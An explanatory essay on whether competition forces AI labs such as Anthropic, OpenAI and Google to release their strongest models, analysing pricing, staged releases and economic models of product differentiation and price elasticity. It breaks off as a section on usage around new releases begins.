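# Does competition force AI labs to release their best models, and how much is a small lead worth?

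## How frontier models are sold, and the argument that labs must release them

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. As of December 2026, the leading labs are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models it runs on; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and SpaceX (which took over Elon Musk's xAI) also train models near the top, as do several Chinese companies that give their models away. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a newsletter essay written while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public, puts the number of top labs at perhaps "five, six, or seven", where many people had expected one or two.

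So far these companies have sold most of their strongest models within months of building them. The usual explanation is that competition forces them to, because buyers go to the best model and a lab that holds back loses revenue to its rivals. This explanation combines two separate questions. How much is a small lead worth, in higher prices or in customers won? And does competition leave a lab any freedom to wait? A lab with a valuable lead could still be able to hold a model back for six months, while executives watching their rivals might feel unable to wait a week even if the lead is worth very little.

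### Ways of selling

The simplest way to sell a model is to charge by usage. A developer's software sends text to the lab's computers through an API (application programming interface, a connection between two programs), the model sends text back, and the lab bills for both. Usage is measured in tokens, fragments of text that Anthropic's *Pricing* puts at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. The list price is the published price per million tokens, with a lower rate for input (what the customer sends) and a higher rate for output (what the model produces). A list price of $8/$40 means $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

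Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour coding session with a model priced at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The session uses 50,000 input tokens, for $0.25, and 15,000 output tokens, for $0.375. Hosting adds $0.08, bringing the total to $0.705. If 40,000 of the input tokens are text that the system has already processed and stored, Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price for them, and the total falls to $0.525. Tokens are half price for jobs that can wait, and large customers can negotiate further discounts. The list price is therefore only a rough guide to what anyone pays. Buyers presumably care about the total cost of completing a task, including failed attempts, and a model with twice the list price is cheaper if it does the job with a third of the tokens.

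Anthropic offers its most capable generally available model for technical work (*Claude Fable 5.2*) to subscribers on five plans, from individual users to large enterprises. Unlike usage-based pricing, a flat subscription fee brings in no extra money when the customer uses the model more, which is a problem when computing power is scarce. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic limited how much customers could use Claude at certain times of day and began charging enterprises by consumption, according to The Economist's *Release tension* (2026).

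Labs also build products on top of their models. The most important so far are coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which a model writes, runs and corrects software with little supervision. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Claude Code had more than $2.5 billion of run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) in February 2026, out of about $14 billion for the whole company. Claude Code therefore made up more than a sixth of Anthropic's run-rate revenue less than a year after its public launch.

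Finally, cloud companies resell access to the models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude to their customers, and a business that already rents computers from Amazon can have its Claude usage added to the same bill.

Around 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. Some business buyers can change supplier very easily, which matters for the competition argument. Many of them use the models through an independent application such as the coding tool Cursor, so the IT department can swap one lab's model for another's without anyone having to learn a new interface.

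### Tiers and open-weight models

No lab sells just one model. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic sold four tiers, Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable, and the list price doubled with each step up, from $1/$5 for Haiku to $8/$40 for Fable. Anthropic recommended starting with Opus, the second-highest tier, for most everyday coding and office work. A lab with the best model may therefore earn much of its revenue from its second or third best, and a rival can take customers from it without matching its top tier.

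Besides the paid tiers, buyers can use open-weight models, whose makers publish the parameters (the numbers that training produces) so that anyone with the hardware can run them. Many hosting companies can offer the same open-weight model, so they compete on price. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage records from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models. They found that open models were 90 percent cheaper than closed models with the same measured intelligence. Closed models still kept selling, which suggests that buyers pay for something the intelligence score leaves out.

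### From finished model to product

After training, a model goes through up to three stages before it goes on sale to the public, and a lab can stop at any of them.

A lab's own staff use a new model first, for code and research. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic says that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Models at this stage can be well ahead of anything on sale. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, some of whom described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of these models to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than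 150 years.

In a restricted release, the lab gives only selected customers access to the model. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic offered a preview of its Mythos model to a small group of companies, on the grounds that it was unusually good at finding security holes and that defenders should have it before attackers did. A week later, OpenAI announced a version of GPT-5.4 with strong hacking abilities, for vetted users.

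General release opens a model to any paying customer, though not necessarily with all its capabilities. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes as a "Mythos-class" model made safe for general use, and it has sold the Fable and Mythos lines side by side since then. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that by September anyone could buy Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 was for vetted partners in fields like cybersecurity and the life sciences. When a Fable customer asks about hacking or dangerous biology, Anthropic's safeguards often pass the question to a weaker model. Outside those fields the customer may give up very little. On one benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3. This isn't withholding in any strong sense, although customers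 who need help with cybersecurity, such as a hospital's security team, might disagree.

Withholding means keeping a finished model from general release, for whatever reason. It differs from slowing down at other points, and Anthropic's measures at the end of November 2026 included both. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, which is withholding. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining (the first and largest phase of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, which is not withholding because there is no finished model yet. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more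 capable ones. This wait limits internal use and does not by itself take anything away from customers.

### The argument in four premises

The Big Technology essay wants readers to drop "the assumption that the frontier AI labs will always license their best models". Spelled out, the reasoning behind that assumption goes like this:

1. Rivals are close behind, so a capability lead is short. (A capability lead is how far one lab's best model is ahead of the best rival model, measured in test scores, tasks completed or months.)
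2. Buyers move to a better model, or pay more for it.
3. Selling the model earns more than keeping it for the lab's own use.
4. A lab that waits alone loses, because its rivals do not wait.

Therefore each lab releases the best model it can afford to serve.

The qualification at the end is there because serving a model, which means running it for customers, costs money with every use. A lab that is short of computing power may have a model it cannot offer to everyone at a price they would accept.

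Premise 1 has the most support. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Recent changes in the lead fit that description. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), OpenAI looked unstoppable through the fall of 2025, Google then became the lab to beat, Anthropic had taken over by spring, and OpenAI was back among the top scores with GPT-5.5 in late April. A lab with a three-month lead that waits six weeks to release its model loses half that lead before the first sale.

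But that loss only matters if the lead was worth something, so the argument also depends on premise 2. The two premises conflict more than people tend to notice. If rivals are close behind in time, they are probably also close in quality, which gives buyers little reason to pay extra or switch. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) accepts the first premise (models "depreciate within months") but rejects the second, arguing that the best models are basically commodities and that their similarity pushes prices down. Some buyers are also looking for cheaper models instead of better ones. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026) that the risk of enterprises switching to cheaper models was "existential".

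What counts as "better" in premise 2 also depends on the use. Demirer and colleagues found that no single model dominated across uses. In Anthropic's own comparison table, Fable 5.2 leads its rivals on most tests, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats it on business workflows, 53.9 percent to 51.4 percent. A firm that automates invoices and a firm that writes compilers could each switch to the better model for its work and end up buying from different labs.

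Anthropic's slower revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026 is at least one suggestive case on the other side. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models were worse in practice relative to OpenAI's. He also lists a contentious data-retention rule and seasonal effects as possible causes, so the case is weak evidence on its own.

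People leave Premise 3 unstated more often than the others. It requires comparing two uses of the same model, selling it and keeping it. The Big Technology essay argues that a lab with a narrow lead might do better to keep the model and build products that its competitors can't. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* describes another drawback of selling: once a leading model is out, open-model makers distil it, training their own models on its outputs, and the product becomes a commodity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has disavowed hoarding, saying, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

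The "must" in the argument comes from premise 4, which lab executives have themselves invoked. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that when Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models far outpaced safety research, one executive justified the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that a *coordinated* slowdown would gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage, which suggests that an uncoordinated one would sacrifice some.

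A lab that "loses" may earn less than it might have, or it may fall out of the race. Only the second would mean that labs must release their best models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial chunks of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is a chief executive's account of their own company, but if it is accurate, it supports the weaker reading and counts against the stronger one, since Anthropic is still at the front. Investors did not treat the November pause as ruinous either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares jumped on the news.

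### Price, share and profit

People who say that a better model "pays off" may mean that the lab can charge more, wins more of the market, or makes more profit. A lab can have any one of these without the other two.

Take an invented market in which customers need 200 million jobs done each month and two labs split the work evenly. Each charges $1 per job and spends $0.60 on computing, so each makes $40 million a month before the cost of training. Then one lab releases a better model. Here are three ways it could go for that lab:

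| Outcome | Price per job | Computing cost per job | Jobs sold | Market share | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | $1.00 | $0.60 | 100 million | 50% | $40 million |
| Higher price only | $1.25 | $0.80 | 80 million | 40% | $36 million |
| Larger share only | $1.00 | $0.75 | 130 million | 65% | $32.5 million |
| Larger profit only | $1.00 | $0.50 | 100 million | 50% | $50 million |

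If the lab charges more for the new model, it keeps only the customers who value quality most, and the model is expensive enough to run that the lab makes less money than before. If it holds the old price to gain market share, it attracts many more customers but earns less on each. In the profitable case, no customers switch and none pay more, but the better model needs fewer attempts per job, and the lab keeps the savings.

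A lab has pricing leverage if it can charge more than a slightly weaker rival without losing the customers it wants to keep. Charging a higher price is not enough. The lab in the second row of the table raised its price but has no pricing leverage, unless it didn't want to keep the 20 million jobs it lost.

Premise 2 is about price and share, while premise 3 is about profit, so evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other. For example, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to data from the corporate-card company Ramp cited by Axios. The data measure share, and would be the same if Anthropic had lost money to win those customers.

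## What a small quality lead is worth in economic theory

Suppose two labs sell models that buyers regard as identical, and each job costs either lab 60 cents in computing. If one lab charges $1, the other can charge 99 cents and take every customer, and the first can then charge 98 cents. The undercutting stops at 60 cents, where neither lab earns anything towards the cost of training. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described this kind of price competition in 1883, and two sellers are enough to produce it. A lab with a better model can escape it, but how much that lab earns depends on the size of its lead and on how much buyers differ.

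### When every buyer values quality equally

If one lab's model is better than its rival's by Δq units of quality, and every buyer values a unit of quality at v dollars per job, then the better model is worth v·Δq more per job to all of them. The rival loses money if it charges less than its cost per job, c, so the leader can take the whole market at any price below c + v·Δq.

In a hypothetical market of 200 million jobs a month, if the better model is worth one cent more per job, the leader charges $0.61, wins every customer and makes $2 million a month. If it is worth 30 cents more, the leader still wins every customer, but charges $0.90 and makes $60 million a month. A tiny lead therefore wins the whole market but earns very little, and a one-cent lead earns nothing if the better model also costs a cent more per job to run.

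A one-cent lead lets the lab charge one cent more than its rival, and losing that lead would cost it $2 million a month. An executive who watched only market share would fear a much larger loss, because all buyers in this example move to the better model, as premise 2 predicts.

### When buyers differ

Real buyers value quality differently. A bank that uses a model to check contracts will pay more for accuracy than a student who wants a summary. In *Monopoly and Product Quality*, Mussa and Rosen (1978) gave each buyer a number, θ (theta), the amount that buyer would pay for one more unit of quality. Buyers in their model all agree on which product is better and differ only in how much they would pay for the extra quality. Economists call this vertical differentiation.

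*Monopolistic competition and product differentiation* (Sun, 2016) and *Product differentiation* (Nilssen) work through the standard version with two firms. A buyer with taste θ who buys a product of quality s gets a benefit of θs minus the price. Tastes are spread evenly between a and a + 1. Both firms have the same cost per unit, c, and every buyer buys one unit from one of them. The quality gap is Δs, the leader charges P and the follower charges p.

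A buyer chooses the leader if the extra quality is worth more to them than the extra price, that is, if θΔs is greater than P − p. The buyer who is exactly indifferent has θ = (P − p)/Δs. Keener buyers go to the leader and the rest go to the follower, so the market shares are:

- Leader: a + 1 − (P − p)/Δs
- Follower: (P − p)/Δs − a

If the leader raises its price by a dollar, it gains a dollar from each customer who stays, but its share falls by 1/Δs, and it loses its margin, P − c, on each customer who leaves. At the best price the gain and the loss balance:

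a + 1 − (P − p)/Δs = (P − c)/Δs, which gives P = (p + c + (a + 1)Δs)/2

The same reasoning for the follower gives p = (P + c − aΔs)/2. Each firm's best price depends on the other's, and only one pair of prices satisfies both equations:

- Leader's price: c + (a + 2)Δs/3
- Follower's price: c + (1 − a)Δs/3

Substituting these prices into the market shares gives (a + 2)/3 for the leader and (1 − a)/3 for the follower, so the shares don't depend on the size of the quality gap. With a = 0.4, the leader has 80 percent of the market and the follower 20 percent, even if the gap is barely detectable.

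The next table applies this to the market of 200 million jobs. Computing costs $0.60 per job, and buyers value a unit of quality at $0.40 to $1.40.

| Quality gap (Δs) | Leader's price | Follower's price | Market shares | Leader's monthly profit | Follower's monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.40 | $0.80 | 80% / 20% | $128 million | $8 million |
| 0.5 | $1.00 | $0.70 | 80% / 20% | $64 million | $4 million |
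| 0.1 | $0.68 | $0.62 | 80% / 20% | $12.8 million | $0.8 million |
| 0.01 | $0.608 | $0.602 | 80% / 20% | $1.28 million | $0.08 million |

Market shares stay the same when the quality gap narrows, because buyers become quicker to switch over price. Both firms then cut their margins in the same proportion as the gap, which leaves the same buyer indifferent between them. If the two labs in the third row traded places, the old leader's market share would fall from 80 percent to 20 percent, and its profit would fall by $12 million a month in a market where buyers spend about $134 million.

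The result depends on several assumptions. The 80 and 20 figures come from assuming that tastes are evenly spread. A different spread would generally give different shares, but they still would not depend on the size of the quality gap. The assumption of equal costs matters more, because when the gap is small, even a slightly higher running cost can cancel the leader's advantage. Every buyer must also find the follower's product worth its price, since otherwise some leave the market and the shares start to depend on quality. Finally, buyers must know the quality of both products and be able to switch for free, and each lab must have enough computers to serve all the customers it attracts.

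Tastes must also differ enough. If a is 1 or more, the keenest buyer values quality at most twice as much as the least keen, and the follower gets no customers even when it sells at cost. The leader then charges c + aΔs, the same formula as in the earlier case of identical buyers, with the least keen buyer's taste, a, in place of v.

### Two firms, or more than two

Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, reached similar results for buyers who differ in income, and they also let the firms choose their quality. When the two qualities are close, the size of the gap again doesn't affect how buyers split between the firms, but both firms' revenues grow as the gap widens. The weaker firm therefore earns more when the stronger one improves, because they compete less on price. On this theory, a lab in second place might benefit if the leader pulled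 further ahead, but it would lose by exactly matching the leader's quality, because both labs' prices would then fall to cost.

This arrangement depends on there being only two firms. Shaked and Sutton assume that the richest buyer has between two and four times the income of the poorest. In that case, competition between the two best products pushes prices so low that nobody would take a third, weaker product even for free. If three or more firms are in the market, none wants to be the weakest, so at least two make the highest-quality product they can, and no firm earns anything.

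This is probably the closest the theory comes to the claim that labs must sell their best models. But the "must" is weaker than it looks, because once two rivals sell the best possible product, a third firm earns nothing whether or not it matches them. If it waited, it would lose customers but no profit.

In Shaked and Sutton's account, a third firm would foresee all this and never enter. The AI industry has more than two top labs, so the account doesn't fully fit it. Buyers may differ by far more than a factor of four, which would leave room for more firms. Or they may differ in what they want from a model as well as in how much they would pay. Or investors may be covering losses in the hope that some labs will drop out.

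### What a monopolist would do

In Mussa and Rosen's analysis, a monopolist still sells its best product. This is a reason to doubt that the sale of top AI models is evidence of competitive pressure.

The monopolist knows that some buyers value quality more than others but can't tell which. Say casual users value a unit of quality at $1 and professionals value it at $2. A basic version with 10 units sells to casual users for $10. A professional would get $20 of value from it and so gain $10, which means the premium version must leave professionals at least $10 better off too. If the premium version has 20 units, worth $40 to professionals, the seller can charge at most $30 for it. If the seller then cuts the basic version to 8 units and charges $8, a professional would gain only $8 by buying it, so the premium price can rise to $32.

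The monopolist therefore makes its cheap versions worse than they would be under competition, but not its best version. The keenest buyers get the same quality as in a competitive market but pay more. If labs behaved like this, they would sell their strongest models with or without rivals, and competition would mainly affect the price. But Mussa and Rosen consider only the profit from sales. A seller might choose differently if it could put the product to valuable use itself or feared what customers might do with it.

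Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, extended this analysis to AI. A buyer of tokens has many tasks, each with its own value, and the lab can't see how the buyer divides tokens among them. If extra tokens follow the same pattern of diminishing returns on every task, a single number summarizes all of the buyer's tasks and serves as θ. The lab can then sort buyers by offering a menu of token budgets, much as it does with subscription plans.

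Later slides by Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin add a group of open-weight competitors that sell at cost. Buyers fall into three ranges:

- Buyers with low-value work use only the open models.
- Buyers in the middle use the leader's model, but the leader has to offer them enough usage that they don't top up with open models.
- Buyers with high-value work get the offer they would get from a monopolist.

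According to *How should AI be priced?* (2026), a Toulouse School of Economics interview about this research, a lab with a closed model responds best by cutting prices for the middle group. A lead over cheap open models is therefore worth most among the buyers with the most valuable work, where open models put no pressure on the price. We can't infer anything from this about two closed labs a few months apart, the case that matters most for premise 2. The slides list competition between differentiated models as future work.

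In the interview, Smolin also takes the flat price per token that labs charge developers as a sign that labs are putting growth ahead of profit. In the theory, a flat price maximizes the total value that buyers and seller create together, while a profit-maximizing lab would use a more complicated pricing scheme. Smolin may be right, but Bertrand competition would also push labs towards a flat price close to cost, whether or not they wanted growth.

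### When a small score gap is worth a lot

In these formulas, the quality gap is a difference in value to the buyer, but labs publish test scores. A small difference in scores can mean a large difference in value, and vice versa.

*Pricing and Competition for Generative AI* (Mahmood, 2024) gives a simple way to convert a quality lead into a price difference. If buyers keep trying until the model succeeds, they should compare models by the price per attempt divided by the chance of success. A model that is twice as likely to succeed is worth up to twice the price. By this rule, Gemini 4 Carbon's narrow lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on business workflows would let Google charge about 5 percent more per attempt.

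A small difference in accuracy matters more when a job has many steps. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, a single error ruins it, and an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 0.99^100 of its jobs, or 36.6 percent, while one that gets each step right 98 percent of the time finishes 13.3 percent. The better model needs 2.7 attempts per finished job on average, and the weaker one needs 7.5. The better model is therefore cheaper per finished job as long as its price per attempt is less than about 2.8 times the weaker model's.

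Anthropic's list price doubles with each tier, so a gap of this size would justify moving up one tier but not two. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) lists the prices of 67 models on June 19, 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.8 cost five times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5. A one-point advantage per step on 100-step jobs would justify the higher price of GPT-5.5 but not that of Opus. However, the true gap between Opus and Haiku may well be larger than one point, and the models may use different numbers of tokens.

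How far should anyone trust the figure of 2.8? It assumes that buyers discover a failure only at the end and then start again from nothing. Software developers rarely work like that. They run tests along the way and save versions that work. The more often the buyer (or the model itself) checks the work, the less the better model is worth:

| How the buyer handles errors in a 100-step job | Price ratio at which the two models cost the same |
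|---|---|
| Finds them at the end and starts again | 2.76 |
| Notices each one at once, but starts again | 1.89 |
| Checks and saves every ten steps, and redoes only a failed block | 1.11 |
| Checks every step and redoes only that step | 1.01 |

With perfect checking, a model with half the error rate is worth 1 percent more. But these figures assume that checking is free, which it often isn't. If checking each attempt takes $10 of a person's time, and the weaker model costs $1 per attempt, the better model is worth using at up to about $20 per attempt. When failures are expensive to find, the price of tokens hardly matters, and a small gain in reliability can justify a very large difference in price.

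Errors are probably not independent either. A model that misreads the instructions at step 3 will make many related mistakes later in the same job. If errors cluster like this, they spoil fewer jobs, and the two models' completion rates are closer than 36.6 and 13.3 percent. But if the weaker model fails at a job for a reason that persists, no number of attempts will finish it, and the 2.8 figure understates what the better model is worth to a buyer who needs that job done.

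Mahmood notes that users may also give up after a fixed number of rounds, and that conversations in two public collections averaged 2.3 and 1.3 rounds. Those were chats, so they are at best a rough guide to how long a company would persist with a coding agent. For a buyer who stops after two attempts, the choice of model affects whether the 100-step job gets done at all. The better model finishes it within two attempts 60 percent of the time, and the weaker one 25 percent.

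Many jobs are short or easy, and a small lead is worth less on them. On five-step jobs, the two models finish 95.1 and 90.4 percent, so the better one is worth about 5 percent more per attempt. If both models summarize an email correctly almost every time, the better one is worth almost nothing extra. A company that sorts support tickets may therefore gain almost nothing from a lead that is very valuable to a company running day-long software projects.

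### When equally good models suit different buyers

So far we have assumed that all buyers agree on which model is better. In practice, one programmer may prefer Claude's style of code and another may prefer GPT's, or a firm may have spent months writing instructions that work well with one of them. *Second-degree Price Discrimination* (2025) points out that more advanced language models reason better but may take longer to run, so a buyer in a hurry could prefer the weaker one. It also finds that even tiny differences in taste can change the best prices for a single seller with two versions.

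Economists call differences of this kind horizontal differentiation, and the standard way to analyze them goes back to Harold Hotelling in 1929. In the model, buyers are spread evenly along a line that represents taste, with one firm at each end. A product is worth t dollars less to a buyer at the opposite end of the line than to a buyer at its own end. If the two products are equally good, each firm charges its unit cost c plus t and gets half the market, so both make a profit even though neither has a lead.

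Sun then makes one firm's product better by an amount worth β dollars to every buyer. As long as β is less than 3t, the results are:

- Leader's price: c + t + β/3
- Follower's price: c + t − β/3
- Leader's market share: 1/2 + β/(6t)

Suppose t is 30 cents in the market of 200 million jobs. With equal models, each lab charges $0.90 and makes a profit of $30 million a month. If one lab has a lead worth 3 cents per job, the leader charges $0.91, its rival charges $0.89, and the leader gets 51.7 percent of the market. The leader's monthly profit is then about $32 million and its rival's is about $28 million.

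If all buyers had the same tastes, a 3-cent lead would win the whole market. Because tastes differ here, it moves fewer than 2 percent of customers, and a lab would need a 90-cent lead to win everyone. This greatly affects whether a lab can wait to release a better model. A lab that went from 3 cents ahead to 3 cents behind would lose about an eighth of its profit, whereas in the vertical case it would lose most of its customers and nearly all of its profit.

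AI models surely differ both in quality and in how well they fit particular uses, and Gabszewicz and Thisse (1986), in *On the Nature of Competition with Differentiated Products*, show that these two kinds of difference lead to different competitive outcomes. Demirer and colleagues found that no single model dominated across uses, which suggests that differences in fit are substantial. How large they are compared with differences in quality depends on how strongly buyers respond to each, which economists can estimate from usage records.

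### One price for many tasks

A lab that sells by the token usually charges the same list price whatever the customer does with the tokens. Mahmood's main results are about how this affects competition between two firms whose models are good at different tasks. The first firm sets a single price, and the second sees it and sets its own. For each task, buyers then choose the model that costs less per success. To win another task, a firm has to lower its price on all of them.

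Suppose the second lab's model is 1.5 times as likely as the first lab's to succeed at coding, and 1.2 times as likely to succeed at processing invoices. The first lab charges $1 per attempt. The second lab can charge $1.50 and win only coding, or $1.20 and win both. If 70 out of 100 customers want coding, it earns $105 from coding alone or $120 from both tasks, so it takes both and the first lab earns nothing. If 90 out of 100 want coding, it earns $135 from coding alone and is happy to leave invoices to its rival. (This ignores customers who drop out when the price rises, whom Mahmood includes.)

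Cutting its price doesn't help the first lab in the 70-customer case. If it charges 50 cents, the second lab's two options are each worth half as much, and taking both tasks is still the better one. Mahmood proves that, with two tasks and a standard assumption about how demand falls as prices rise, the first firm earns nothing at any price if its rival's relative advantages on the two tasks are similar enough. In the example, the ratio of the advantages is 1.2/1.5, or 0.8, so the first lab is shut out whenever fewer than 80 percent of customers want coding.

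The second firm, however, always wins at least one task, even if its model is worse at both. If it were only 0.75 times as likely to succeed at coding and 0.6 times as likely to succeed at invoices, it could charge 60 cents and win both. This part of the result depends on Mahmood's leaving out the cost of running the models, because a lab that spends 70 cents on computing per attempt can't charge 60 cents for long.

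Mahmood concludes that the first company to enter a new market needs a model that performs exceedingly well on at least one task, at a level its competitors can't match. A lab that expects rivals to follow soon would therefore be safer with a large lead on one task than with a modest lead on all of them. The result also gives a lab without such a large lead a reason to wait, because releasing first shows its rivals the price they have to beat.

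That reason may be weaker for real labs. In Mahmood's analysis each firm sets its price once, but real labs can change a list price whenever they like. The first lab could therefore respond to its rival's price with a new one, which would make going second less of an advantage. Mahmood also names a benefit of going first that the analysis omits. An early release brings in usage data, which the lab can use to improve its next model.

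## What usage data show about price and quality

Most public evidence on how buyers weigh price against quality comes from OpenRouter, which publishes how many tokens each model processes. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), a buyer there pays the developer's posted price plus a small fee and can switch models by changing one string of text. Weekly volume grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. *AI Premium* (Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter still handles only about 2 percent of the world's monthly token use.

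Demirer and colleagues also had Microsoft's records of what business customers on its Azure cloud used each day between July 2023 and June 2025. OpenRouter offers nearly every model, but its data include little about the buyers. Azure's records track individual firms, but Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models in those years, so the records can't show a firm switching from OpenAI to Anthropic.

### How much buyers respond to price

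Economists measure how buyers respond to price with elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought falls when the price rises by one percent. The easiest way to estimate it is to compare expensive models with cheap ones. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, does this with records of more than 100 trillion tokens. Models priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage, an elasticity of about 0.06. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash but processed about one and a half times as many tokens. The study concludes that closed-model companies keep their pricing power for the most important work.

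But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the stronger model, so it attracted customers whom its price would otherwise have driven away. If every lab set its prices in line with quality, expensive and cheap models could be equally popular, even if buyers would leave any lab that charged 10 percent too much. The comparison therefore can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had raised its price.

To find that out, we need a price that changes while the model stays the same, but most closed models keep their launch price for as long as they are sold. Demirer and colleagues found a price change in 0.9 percent of usage-weighted weekly observations for closed models, compared with 10.5 percent for open-weight models.

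Demirer and colleagues therefore estimated elasticities from open-weight models alone. Different hosts charge different prices for the same parameters. For each host, model and day, the economists related the number of tokens to the price, allowing for the host's speed, its delay before answering and the length of text it accepts. They ran three versions on 32,539 observations:

- Comparing all hosts and models on the same day gives an elasticity of 0.55.
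- Allowing for each model's average popularity raises it to 1.08.
- Allowing also for each host's usual volume of each model, and for each model's ups and downs from day to day, gives 1.11.

The jump from 0.55 to 1.08 shows how much differences in quality can hide. Demirer and colleagues prefer the 1.08 estimate, but its margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. They call the estimates preliminary, and the abstract of their 2026 version, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, doesn't mention them.

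An elasticity near one is low for hosts that sell the same model, since Bertrand's theory predicts that the cheapest host would take every customer. But the hosts differ in speed and reliability, and some buyers probably choose one and stop checking prices. OpenRouter's software also picks the host for many requests, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from the software rather than from buyers.

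In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a supervised student paper from New York University, Lisk (2026) tried to include closed models. Because their prices barely change, Lisk grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value products and tracked each group's average price from August 2025 to February 2026. The estimated elasticity was 0.78, or 1.10 under a different assumption about total market size. Neither figure deserves much weight, because a group's average price also falls when users switch to a cheaper model within it, even if no model's price has changed.

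Lisk's other result held up better when the assumptions changed. When the price of one large product rose 10 percent, usage of each rival of the same kind (open or closed) rose about 1.3 percent, and usage of each rival of the other kind rose less than 0.1 percent. Closed labs seem to compete mostly with each other, at least over a few months.

### From elasticity to profit margin

Elasticity matters for premise 2 because a textbook rule connects it to pricing power. Suppose a lab sells Q jobs at price p, and each costs c to run. If the lab raises its price by 1 percent, it gains 0.01pQ from the jobs it keeps. If its elasticity is ε, it also loses ε percent of its jobs, which costs it 0.01εQ(p − c). At the most profitable price the gain equals the loss:

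p = ε(p − c), which gives (p − c)/p = 1/ε

The left-hand side is the profit margin, the share of the price left after running costs. With an elasticity of 1.1, the margin is 1/1.1, or 91 percent, so a job that costs 60 cents to run would sell for $6.60.

| Elasticity | Most profitable margin | Price of a job that costs $0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | None: a higher price always pays | – |
| 1.1 | 91% | $6.60 |
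| 1.5 | 67% | $1.80 |
| 2.5 | 40% | $1.00 |
| 5 | 20% | $0.75 |

Small errors in the elasticity change the result a lot near the top of this table. The error range around 1.11 includes elasticities at which the rule gives no answer and others at which it gives a margin of about 65 percent.

A more basic problem is that the estimate describes companies that host open-weight models. These companies are among the least likely to keep 91 cents of every dollar, because they sell the same product as their rivals and the number of hosts on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 in about a year. If the rule gives an implausible answer for the companies in the data, we shouldn't apply it to Anthropic or OpenAI, whose price changes weren't in the regression.

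One reason the rule goes wrong is that it depends on how customers respond to price over the period for which a seller plans, while Demirer and colleagues measured the response from day to day. A company that has tested its software with one host won't switch the day another host cuts its price by 5 percent, but it may well switch within the year.

Limited capacity also makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. A host whose computers are full can't serve the customers a lower price would bring, so usage hardly changes when it cuts its price. For a lab that is short of computers, c should also include what those computers could have earned from another customer.

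Both of these problems make the 91 percent figure too high, and so does growth. A lab that expects this year's customers to stay may charge far less than the price the rule gives, in which case its actual margin reveals little about its pricing power. But a lab with several models has a reason to charge more than that price, because some customers who leave its best model will move to its second best. We can't tell from these estimates the net effect of these corrections for any closed lab.

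### Who moves when a better model comes out

If a closed model's price rarely changes, we may learn more from its release than from price changes. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracks daily usage on OpenRouter around three releases in early 2025.

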